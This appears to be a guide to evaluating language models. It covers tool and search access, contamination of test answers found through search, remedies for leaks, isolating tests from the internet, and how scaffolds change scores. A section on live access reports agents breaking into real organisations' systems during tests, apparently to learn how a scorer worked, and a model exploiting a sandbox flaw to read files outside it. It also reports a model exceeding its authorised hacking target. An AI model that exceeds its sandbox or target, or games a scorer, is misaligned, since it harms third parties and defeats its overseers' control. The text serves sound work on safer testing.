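A language model without tools can only write text. To multiply two long numbers, it has to work through the digits in its reasoning, and one mistake makes the result wrong. A code interpreter lets the model write a short program, run it and read the output. This removes most calculation errors and lets the model test guesses, for example by checking a suspected pattern on the first ten thousand whole numbers.

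A command line lets the model open files, install software, start long jobs and save notes, so tests of software repair or hacking usually need one. Anthropic provided a command line and package managers, which are programs that install other software, for its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Package managers normally download from the internet, so a tester who provides a command line may unintentionally give the model some internet access. Testers can avoid this by keeping a local copy of the packages.

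Search and browsing let a model look up facts that it doesn't recall or that postdate its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes searching, which returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, from visiting, which opens a page and pulls out the relevant content. A model that can search but not visit sees only the extracts, so "web search" in a model card can describe different levels of access.

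Domain databases hold specialised records, such as medical papers, protein structures or chemical properties. They help when a general search engine would rank popular articles above the right record. They also give the tester more control, since the model can search one known collection instead of the whole web.

Adding tools can change which other settings work best. Anthropic turned reasoning off for Opus 4.6 on the web-research test BrowseComp because the model scored higher that way. A tester who adds tools should therefore check the reasoning setting again. The tester should also check the logs to confirm that the model called the tools, because otherwise the "with tools" score measures performance without them.

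### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

To compare results with reasoning alone and with tools, developers most often use Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred fields. The table lists scores from 2026.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search, page fetching and code execution, with up to 3 million tokens |
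| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | Not detailed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not in the launch table | 57.2% | "w/ tools" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not in the launch table | 65.0% | "w/ tools" |

The Mythos Preview figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results. The DeepSeek pair comes from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that tracks published scores. It notes that DeepSeek's card doesn't describe the tools. The other two rows come from the launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

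Tools raised DeepSeek's score by 17.3 points and Mythos Preview's by 7.9. Mythos Preview leads by about 14 points without tools and about 5 with them, so how far apart the models seem depends on which column a reader sees. DeepSeek's larger gain doesn't show that it uses tools better, because it started with more questions left to get right and its tools may have been more generous. As a share of the questions each model missed without tools, the gains are 30% for DeepSeek and 18% for Mythos Preview, but a difference in tools could also explain that gap.

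The with-tools column is a poor basis for ranking developers. OpenAI compares Astra's 57.2% with 65.0% for Fable 5.1 without naming the tools either model had. It also reports each model's highest score across effort levels, which other developers may not do. The grader can differ too. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade Opus 4.6's answers and Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos Preview's. With 2,500 questions, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so these differences in method are a bigger concern than chance.

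The choice of search engine may also matter. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, compares search providers on HLE questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3% using Perplexity's search for a single turn, whereas OpenAI's launch table lists the same model at 63.6% with tools. The gap could come from the search engine, the choice of questions or both. OpenRouter's top result is based on 84 questions, with a 95% range from 67.4% to 85.0%. No whole number of correct answers out of 84 gives 75.3%, so OpenRouter apparently scored its configurations on different numbers of questions.

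A net gain can also hide losses. Let b be the number of questions a model solves only with tools, c the number it solves only without them, and n the total. Then

gain = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Mythos Preview's gain of 7.9 points is a net gain of about 198 questions. The model could have gained 198 and lost none, or gained 398 and lost 200. In the second case, the tools often caused wrong answers, and a better set-up might recover many of the lost questions. Readers can't tell which happened if developers publish only the two totals. Repeated runs of each condition would also help separate the effect of the tools from ordinary variation between runs.

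### Comparing models with people

Comparing a model with human experts can be misleading if they took the test under different conditions. Suppose the experts could search the web and the model could not. If the model still scores higher, the finding is fairly solid, because search would probably have raised its score further. If it scores lower, the cause might be weaker ability or the lack of search. If only the model could search, a higher score may reflect its access to search, while a lower score is good evidence that it falls short of the experts.

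GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions that were meant to be impossible to answer with a search engine. Skilled people from other fields, given unrestricted web access, spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 65% for specialists in the field. The 34% is therefore a useful baseline for a model with search. For a model without search, it is a stricter baseline than the score of unaided outsiders would be.

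The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists, who were allowed to use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. If o3 had no search tool, the experts had an advantage, so its higher score is stronger evidence of its ability than it looks. But a later model that scored below 22.1% without search might still match the experts if it could search too.

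Changing a test can also make human and model scores less comparable. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions for o3. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a human score on the multiple-choice version is no longer a like-for-like baseline. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to describe how the human test differed from the model's and how they got the best performance from the human participants.

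Human baselines that allowed internet access also become outdated. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, so a person with internet access in 2026 may be getting help from a language model. A tester who repeats an old human baseline should say whether participants could use these answers.

### How much of the gain from search is real

Users and attackers can search the web, so a test without web access may miss much of what a model lets them do. But when a model can search, it is hard to separate the help it can give from answers it merely found. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination, which happens when a model's search returns clues derived from the test itself, often the question together with its answer.

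Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They checked whether the agents retrieved copies of the tests from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. On HLE, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

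The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15 points. These questions made up roughly 3% of the test, so the effect on the whole score is only about half a point. That is enough to reorder two closely ranked models, but it explains little of the benefit of search, which roughly tripled the strongest agent's HLE score. Part of that increase may reflect the product's design, since an agent built around search could do unusually badly without it.

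In another run, the agents could see only pages dated before each test's release. Their HLE and SimpleQA scores fell below the normal level but stayed well above the scores without search. Pages older than a test can't contain a copy of it, so this is good evidence that search gives real help, but it isn't conclusive. The filter relied on dates supplied by the pages, and pages without dates could get through. Some test questions may also have been taken from older web pages.

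Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions with search off and on. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model, to judge whether the pages the agent had read gave away the answer. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Questions with the answer found |
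|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 (24%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 (8%) |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 (3%) |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 (3%) |
| HLE, medical subset | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 (2%) |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 (1%) |

On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, although the agent found explicit answers to only 1% of the questions. Those answers can explain at most one point of the gain, so most of it probably came from legitimate research. On MedMCQA, leaks could account for more. With search on, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right, compared with about 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were otherwise typical, leaks contributed between 2 and 5 points of the 15-point gain. The contribution would be 2 points if ordinary search would have helped as much on the leaked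 questions as on the rest, and 5 if it wouldn't have helped at all.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, citing HLE. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those with no suspicious link in its search results, but that gap is a weak measure of inflation. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the questions, which could add at most two points. By the same measure, contamination would have lowered the scores on MedQA and MedMCQA, where the agent did better on questions without suspicious links. The gaps more likely arise because the two groups of questions differ in difficulty. The detector caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers identified on Medbullets, so the counts in the table are probably somewhat low.

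A model can come across leaked answers without its score rising much. When Wang and colleagues ran Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so those pages can hardly have changed the result. Leaks could inflate the score much more on a test where the model does poorly without search.

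A restricted database can also expose leaked answers. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a catalogue of medical papers, found no leaked answers on MedQA. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers, its leak rate was 78%. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. PubMedQA normally gives the model the relevant abstract, so finding it is fair in a test of research skills but defeats a test of what the model already knows.

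Models can answer some questions in search tests from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed all search and browsing tools from eleven models, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62% of the Chinese version. A high BrowseComp score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at searching. Even a test designed for search needs a run without search tools, to establish how much the model could have answered from memory.

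### Ways to keep models from finding the answers

Testers have several remedies, and each leaves something out.

| Remedy | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Stops the model from opening sites known to hold the test | Copies turn up on other sites |
| Date limit | Hides pages published after the test | Undated pages get through, and useful recent pages disappear |
| Cached copy of the web | Lets every model search the same stored pages | It goes out of date and leaves out interactive sites |
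| Private or new questions | Leaves no published answer to find | They are expensive, and outsiders can't easily check them |
| Transcript review | Finds leaks after the run | Reviewers miss some, and need full logs |

A blocklist takes little effort to set up, and Anthropic publishes the one it uses for HLE. But in Han and colleagues' tests, blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly. They suspect that papers, blogs and copies on other sites also helped the agents. Wang and colleagues found one leaked answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. Blocking whole sites such as GitHub would stop more leaks, but it would also block software documentation that a legitimate user would read.

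A cached copy of the web suits controlled comparisons best. The live web changes from week to week, so two models tested a month apart don't take quite the same test, even if their tools have the same names. Testers can also search the stored pages for leaked answers and remove them before the run. The main drawback is that a cache is less realistic than the live web. If it contains only pages relevant to the questions, finding them becomes too easy, and if it leaves out an important source, a model that researches well will score poorly.

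OpenAI recommends private or newly made tasks where possible, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it. OpenAI used newly made tasks for Astra after concerns that older software vulnerabilities had affected its results. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On a new version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The drop may be due partly to harder tasks, so it doesn't measure contamination directly. But it does show that Astra can't reliably exploit every vulnerability it is given, despite its perfect score on the original version.

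Private questions also need protection during the test. A model that pastes a question into a live search engine sends it to an outside company, which may keep it. Over many runs, a private test can leak this way without anyone publishing it.

Transcript review works alongside the other remedies. For Opus 4.6 on HLE, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag possible leaks. People then checked the flagged cases, and Anthropic marked confirmed ones wrong. On 17 February 2026, it lowered the published score from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved detector had found three more cases. *Agent2World* (2025), a study of AI systems that write simulations, used a simpler automatic check that counted a task as contaminated if the retrieved pages and the correct solution shared any ten consecutive words or symbols. The check found no cases in 50 tasks across two tests. It is easy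 to reproduce, but it would miss a solution that a web page had reworded.

Once reviewers find a leak, they have to decide how to score the affected answer. If they mark it wrong, they assume that the model couldn't have solved the question without the leak. They can test this assumption by rerunning the question with the leak removed. On BrowseComp, rerunning the 11 leaked questions lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 0.2 points, whereas marking them all wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 5 of 11 leaked questions correctly on the second run, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

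Rerunning is therefore the better method when it is practical. Otherwise, the original score and the score with every leak marked wrong give a range that should contain the corrected result, provided the reviewers have found all the leaks. In Anthropic's cases, the range is less than one point wide. On a test like MedMCQA, where the agent found answers to a quarter of the questions, the range would be too wide to be useful, and the tester would need a different test.

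### Why live access became a safety matter

Until recently, the main worry about internet access was that it would spoil test scores. In 2026, agents under test also broke into computer systems unrelated to their tasks. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face's real systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing answer keys.

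At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", because the incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. The card also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated this a low-severity incident.

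These cases show that testers have to check that the environment has no route to the internet, rather than rely on a test plan that specifies "no internet". They also have to monitor the environment during the run, since the model may be better at finding a gap than the people who built it. Hacking tests need the most care because they give an agent the tools and a reason to break into something, and one wrong network setting may let it attack a real company instead of the practice target.

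In response to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and measures whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't justify giving Astra live internet access during a hacking test, because the result comes from the developer's own test and Astra might still go beyond its target on a different task.

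### Balancing isolation and full elicitation

Running a test without internet access makes it safer and its score easier to trust, but the score may understate what the model can do. An attacker using a model can read manuals, download software and look up recently published vulnerabilities. A model in a sealed environment may fail because it lacks one page of documentation. Its score is still a valid lower bound on capability, but a claim that rules out a capability for attackers with internet access has to allow for what the model was missing.

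Testers can recover much of this without giving the model internet access. They can stock the sealed environment with manuals, software packages and a large collection of stored web pages, then read the transcripts of failed attempts to see what the model tried to look up. If many failures follow a blocked download, they can add the missing file and run the task again. Some tests have offline versions. For computer use, OpenAI used a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access. Such a subset suits comparisons, but its scores don't show how a model would do on the excluded tasks, which need the live web.

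Another option is to split the test into two stages. In the first, the model researches the subject through a monitored search tool but has no command line and no target to attack. In the second, it works in a sealed network with its notes and the hacking tools. This keeps most of the benefit of search while separating the most dangerous tools from the live internet. The split doesn't represent an attacker who switches between research and hacking, so the score may still be too low. The search tool also needs limits, because even a request for a web page can send information out or trigger an action on the server that receives it.

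A tester could also estimate the effect of internet access on similar but harmless tasks and apply that estimate to the dangerous ones. This is the weakest of these methods, because the effect can differ greatly even between similar tests. Search added 2 points on MedQA and 15 on MedMCQA for the same agent, though both tests consist of medical exam questions. An estimate from harmless tasks can suggest that the lack of internet access matters, but it can't reliably show how much.

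For most other subjects, a fully sealed test is too unrealistic. Almost every real user will have search, and a model answering questions about medicine or history through a search tool has little opportunity to damage anything. The greater danger is a misleading score, and private questions with full transcript review are usually enough to guard against it. Dangerous biology needs an intermediate approach. The model needs access to the scientific literature for the test to resemble a real attacker's situation, but a stored copy can provide most of that access.

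### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down whom the claim is about, then list the tools that person would have. For strong elicitation, add any further tool that the person could set up within the budget. For a controlled comparison, give every model the same tools and the same search provider.
2. Run a small pilot and check that the model can call each tool successfully. Repeat part of the pilot at another reasoning setting, since the best one may change once tools are available.
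3. Decide on internet access separately. Use a sealed network with practice targets for hacking tests and for any other test in which the model might act against outside systems. Elsewhere, start from the access the relevant user would have.
4. Before a sealed run, have someone other than the builder look for routes out, including package managers and shared storage. Set an alarm for unexpected connections and name a person who can stop the run.
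5. Test both with and without internet access when the questions are public, when the human baseline used different conditions, or when the result will support a rule-out claim. If live access is too dangerous, use stored pages for the second condition. Keep everything else the same, and report how many questions the model gained and lost.
6. Run search tests without any tools as well, to find out how much the model answers from memory.
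7. Log the tools and their versions, the search provider, the dates of the run, the blocklist, and every query, address and tool call. Save the text of the pages the model opened, because they may change or disappear. Record blocked requests and all outgoing connections too.
8. Review the logs for leaked answers before publishing. Run affected questions again without the leak, and report how many there were and the score before and after the correction.

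The seventh step is often impossible for commercial research agents. According to Wang and colleagues, these agents return a summary and a list of web addresses but not the full record of their searches. An outside tester can still open the listed pages and look for the test questions and answers, as Wang and colleagues did with Gemini. But if the agent doesn't list every page it read, this check can miss a leak on an unlisted page.

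## Choosing the scaffold

Two testers can give a model the same tools, token budget and reasoning setting and still get very different scores if they use different scaffolds. The scaffold controls what the model reads before each step and what happens to the text it writes, so a poor scaffold can lower the score even when the other settings are good.

### One turn of an agent loop

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. On a long task, it knows only what the scaffold sends it each time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe a run in which GPT-5.4 had to reproduce a published result by running the paper's own code. One turn of such a run goes roughly like this:

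1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the list of tools, the task and the record of the work so far.
2. The model reasons and then writes a tool call, in this case a command to run the paper's demo script.
3. The scaffold checks that it can read the call and runs the command in a sandbox.
4. The script crashes. The scaffold collects the error message and may shorten it.
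5. The scaffold adds the call and the error message to the record, and the next turn begins.

GPT-5.4 worked out from the crash's error message that a folder path was too long for the program's parallel workers, so it switched them off and ran the script to the end. If the scaffold had cut the useful line from that message, the model would have had to guess the cause.

### Where scaffolds differ

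The tool interface is the format the model must use for its actions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, the model may answer in free text that names an available action or in a structured format with exactly one action. A click also needs two whole numbers from 0 to 63. A model can choose the right move and still fail if it writes it in a format the scaffold can't read.

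When the record gets too long, some scaffolds delete the oldest messages and others summarise them, which developers call compaction.

Retrying a request that timed out only corrects a technical fault, but letting the model restart the task gives it another attempt, which the tester should count against the budget.

Scaffolds differ most in how they handle planning and checking. METR (2026) describes four scaffolds it has compared. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals so that only the best is carried out. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start sub-agents to search code or plan. Codex and Claude Code both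 come with long prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list.

More structure doesn't always help. METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 make a four-step plan in Claude Code, find at the fourth step that its solution was weak, and submit it anyway. When Nadgir and colleagues varied the number of sub-agents GPT-5.4 could run at once in Codex from none to nine, its score stayed between 92.3% and 97.4%, a difference of only two tasks out of 39.

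Checking an answer against the task before submission can show that it answers the wrong question. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 18 came from reporting the wrong quantity or calculating it wrongly. Such a check might have caught some of these.

### Estimating what a scaffold adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such improvements on one scale. They asked how much extra training compute would have raised a score by the same amount. Let p be the score of a model trained with compute C, and let p* be its score with some added technique. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach p*, then

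compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 20-fold.

Davidson and colleagues covered tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. AISI cites a similar range, 5 to 20, but 20 isn't a ceiling because many of the original figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate.

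The paper's evidence on scaffolds was thin. It covered three techniques but had enough data to estimate the gain for only one, an agent called LATS, which gained more than 10 on the coding test HumanEval. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the basic prompt, which may explain part of its gain.

Later work has mostly compared scores and costs directly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in more than one scaffold on the same tests. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On most of the tests, changing the scaffold substantially changed the models' ranking.

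They also report that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark and the leaderboard ran Claude Code only with Claude models, which makes the effects of scaffold, model and benchmark hard to separate. The result also depends on which models are in the data, since differences between models of similar ability will explain little of the variation, however much the scaffolds matter.

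### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3. Its games have no instructions, so the model has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

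| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to nearest $1,000, Standard | Cost to nearest $1,000, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

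The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to select what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

OpenAI had found the same problem earlier with a weaker model. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%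 and cut output tokens to about a sixth.

The bottom row of the table suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter harness raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two scaffolds handle the record, probably accounts for much of that gain. ARC Prize didn't publish a run with only one of the two features, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

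The scaffold also changed how much reasoning effort appeared to help. Raising it from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter harness, because the model was already near the ceiling there.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because models from every developer can run under the same conditions. It also thinks that a future general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human ingenuity behind a scaffold built for the task. It has good reason to separate the two, since in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

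That objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter harness, because its two features are general and OpenAI also uses the harness in its products. The 99.9% score is more informative about what Astra can do, but ARC Prize is right to prefer 62.7% for claims that Astra beats other models, because the adapter gave Astra help that the others didn't get.

OpenAI blurred this difference in its launch post. It announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and put its 99.9% score in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run in the company's own scaffold, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but didn't mention there that the other two scores came from the Standard harness.

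The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread through the press. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had repeated the comparison without the caveat. In the Standard harness, Astra still leads Sol by a very large margin, 62.7% to 7.8%. With the two settings on, Sol's nearest comparable score is the 38.3% from July, but Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on a different, semi-private set.

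The 30.2% isn't the highest score Opus 5 can reach either. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold in which Opus 5 cleared every level. Nvidia's scaffold may have had tools or tuning that Astra's lacked, so this doesn't show that the models are equal. But readers can't tell from OpenAI's row how far ahead Astra would be if both models had good scaffolds.

ARC Prize now reports the two harnesses separately and labels each result. Under its testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be chance.

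### Compaction on long hacking tasks

Besides helping in games, compaction helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's long hacking exercises. A model attacking a network may find a password early and need it hours later. If the scaffold has deleted the message containing it, the model has to find the password again or give up. OpenAI concludes that a scaffold without compaction would under-elicit some models. This matters for rule-out claims because the longest attacks are both the most worrying and the most likely to exceed the context window.

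Compaction can lose information too. OpenAI notes that each summary may leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search earlier messages. A tester who writes only "with compaction" therefore doesn't tell readers whether the model could do this, which could matter. The log should show what triggered a summary and what the model could still look up afterwards.

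### Changing the scaffold on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce specific results. The HAL leaderboard originally used CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the test. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. HAL's team then corrected grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Only the rise from 42% to 78% shows the effect of the scaffold, since the 95% also reflects the corrected grading.

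The Claude Code run scored higher than the CORE-Agent run and cost less, at $87 compared with $169, according to HAL's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*. HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored lowest, at 33%, and cost $127.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less, rising from 44% to 62%, and the older Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The team suggested that Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

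Nadgir and colleagues later repaired the benchmark and tested newer models. They corrected or removed tasks with errors and shortcuts and added new tasks, bringing the total to 39.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

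Reasoning settings differ between some of the cells, but GPT-5.4 ran at medium effort in both CORE-Agent and Codex, and its two scores were 44 points apart. Anyone who used CORE-Agent as the shared scaffold would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as good as GPT-5.4, although the two models were one task apart in their developers' own scaffolds.

These results complicate both of the team's explanations. Opus 4.6 is newer and stronger than Opus 4.5, but it did best in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had supposedly become a hindrance. The gap for Opus 4.5 also shrank from 36 points to 8. The two versions of the benchmark contain different tasks, and the new runs may have differed in other ways, so the 36-point gap doesn't reliably measure what Claude Code adds.

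The transcripts help explain how a scaffold can lower a score. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 looked at images of figures in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex, where it mostly took answers from the code's output. Looking at a figure worked well after the code had run properly, but when the model did it because it had given up on the code, it was right only about half the time. Models succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the paper's code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it. Agents in Codex made direct repairs 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents in CORE-Agent.

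One failure came from a fault in the test environment. In CORE-Agent, links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault in the same scaffold, repaired the links and solved the task. Because of such faults, the test partly measured how well a model copes with broken links.

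A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved each task in at least one of its three scaffolds. Some of this is luck, because using three scaffolds also gave the model three attempts at each task. Even so, for a rule-out claim, any task the model solved in at least one scaffold counts as one it can do.

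### When the scaffold makes little difference

METR has found much smaller effects. In February 2026, it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, on the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. When METR resampled its results to check whether the differences could be due to chance, Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, which is effectively a tie. Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

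METR checked some obvious objections. It quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and the estimate barely changed. It also rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing spaces or line breaks. It acknowledges that its versions of the two products were still rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better in it than GPT-5. METR found no statistically significant difference on its tasks, but there could still be a moderate one.

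Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points in HAL's test but made no clear difference in METR's. The main reason may be that the two groups compared it with different scaffolds. HAL used CORE-Agent, whose instructions may have held the model back, while METR used ReAct, which mostly passes on what the model needs and leaves the rest to it. A large gain from a product scaffold can therefore mean that the original scaffold was poor. The tasks also differed, so this explanation isn't certain.

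*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the scaffold's effect on scores depended on the model. The study tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were 4 points apart on the easier level and 6 on the harder one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap on the harder level was 28 points, or 14 if attempts affected by a software defect are counted as failures rather than left out. Opus did worst on that level in the ReAct scaffold, which had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may account for some of the gap. Starace had predicted before the study that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

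A weak model may do worse in a more elaborate scaffold. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 31 of 100 puzzles in a simple loop and 18 in an elaborate scaffold. After training on an expert's guidance, it solved 47 to 52 in the elaborate scaffold, partly because it had learned how to operate the scaffold.

These results suggest that the choice of scaffold matters most when a task is too long for the model's context, when the scaffold discards something the model normally relies on, or when it steers the model towards a bad method. It matters less when a simple loop already gives the model the necessary information. A tester can't always tell in advance which case applies, but running a pilot in two quite different scaffolds and reading the failures is an easy way to find out.

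### Shared, product and tuned scaffolds

A shared scaffold suits controlled comparisons. METR uses two, ReAct and Triframe, and hasn't optimised either for one company's models. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and testing software, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. This makes it less likely that the trend in time horizons comes from the testing software.

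A shared scaffold's rules can affect models unequally, as CORE-Agent's did with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In METR's preliminary results, too, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Choosing a small set of scaffolds in advance and reporting every model's results in each is safer than relying on one. This costs more, and a model could still need a feature that none of the scaffolds has.

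A developer's own product scaffold is the natural choice for testing a claim about ordinary use. The developer may have trained the model to work with it, and customers already use it. But products like Codex are designed for use with a person present. METR saw GPT-5 end runs by offering to do more work if the user wanted, although there was no user. Testers should adapt the prompt for unattended work and report the change. They should also report the product's version, because products change often. Nadgir and colleagues, for example, used Codex version 0.122 for repeated trials of GPT-5.1 and version 0.130.0 for the other models.

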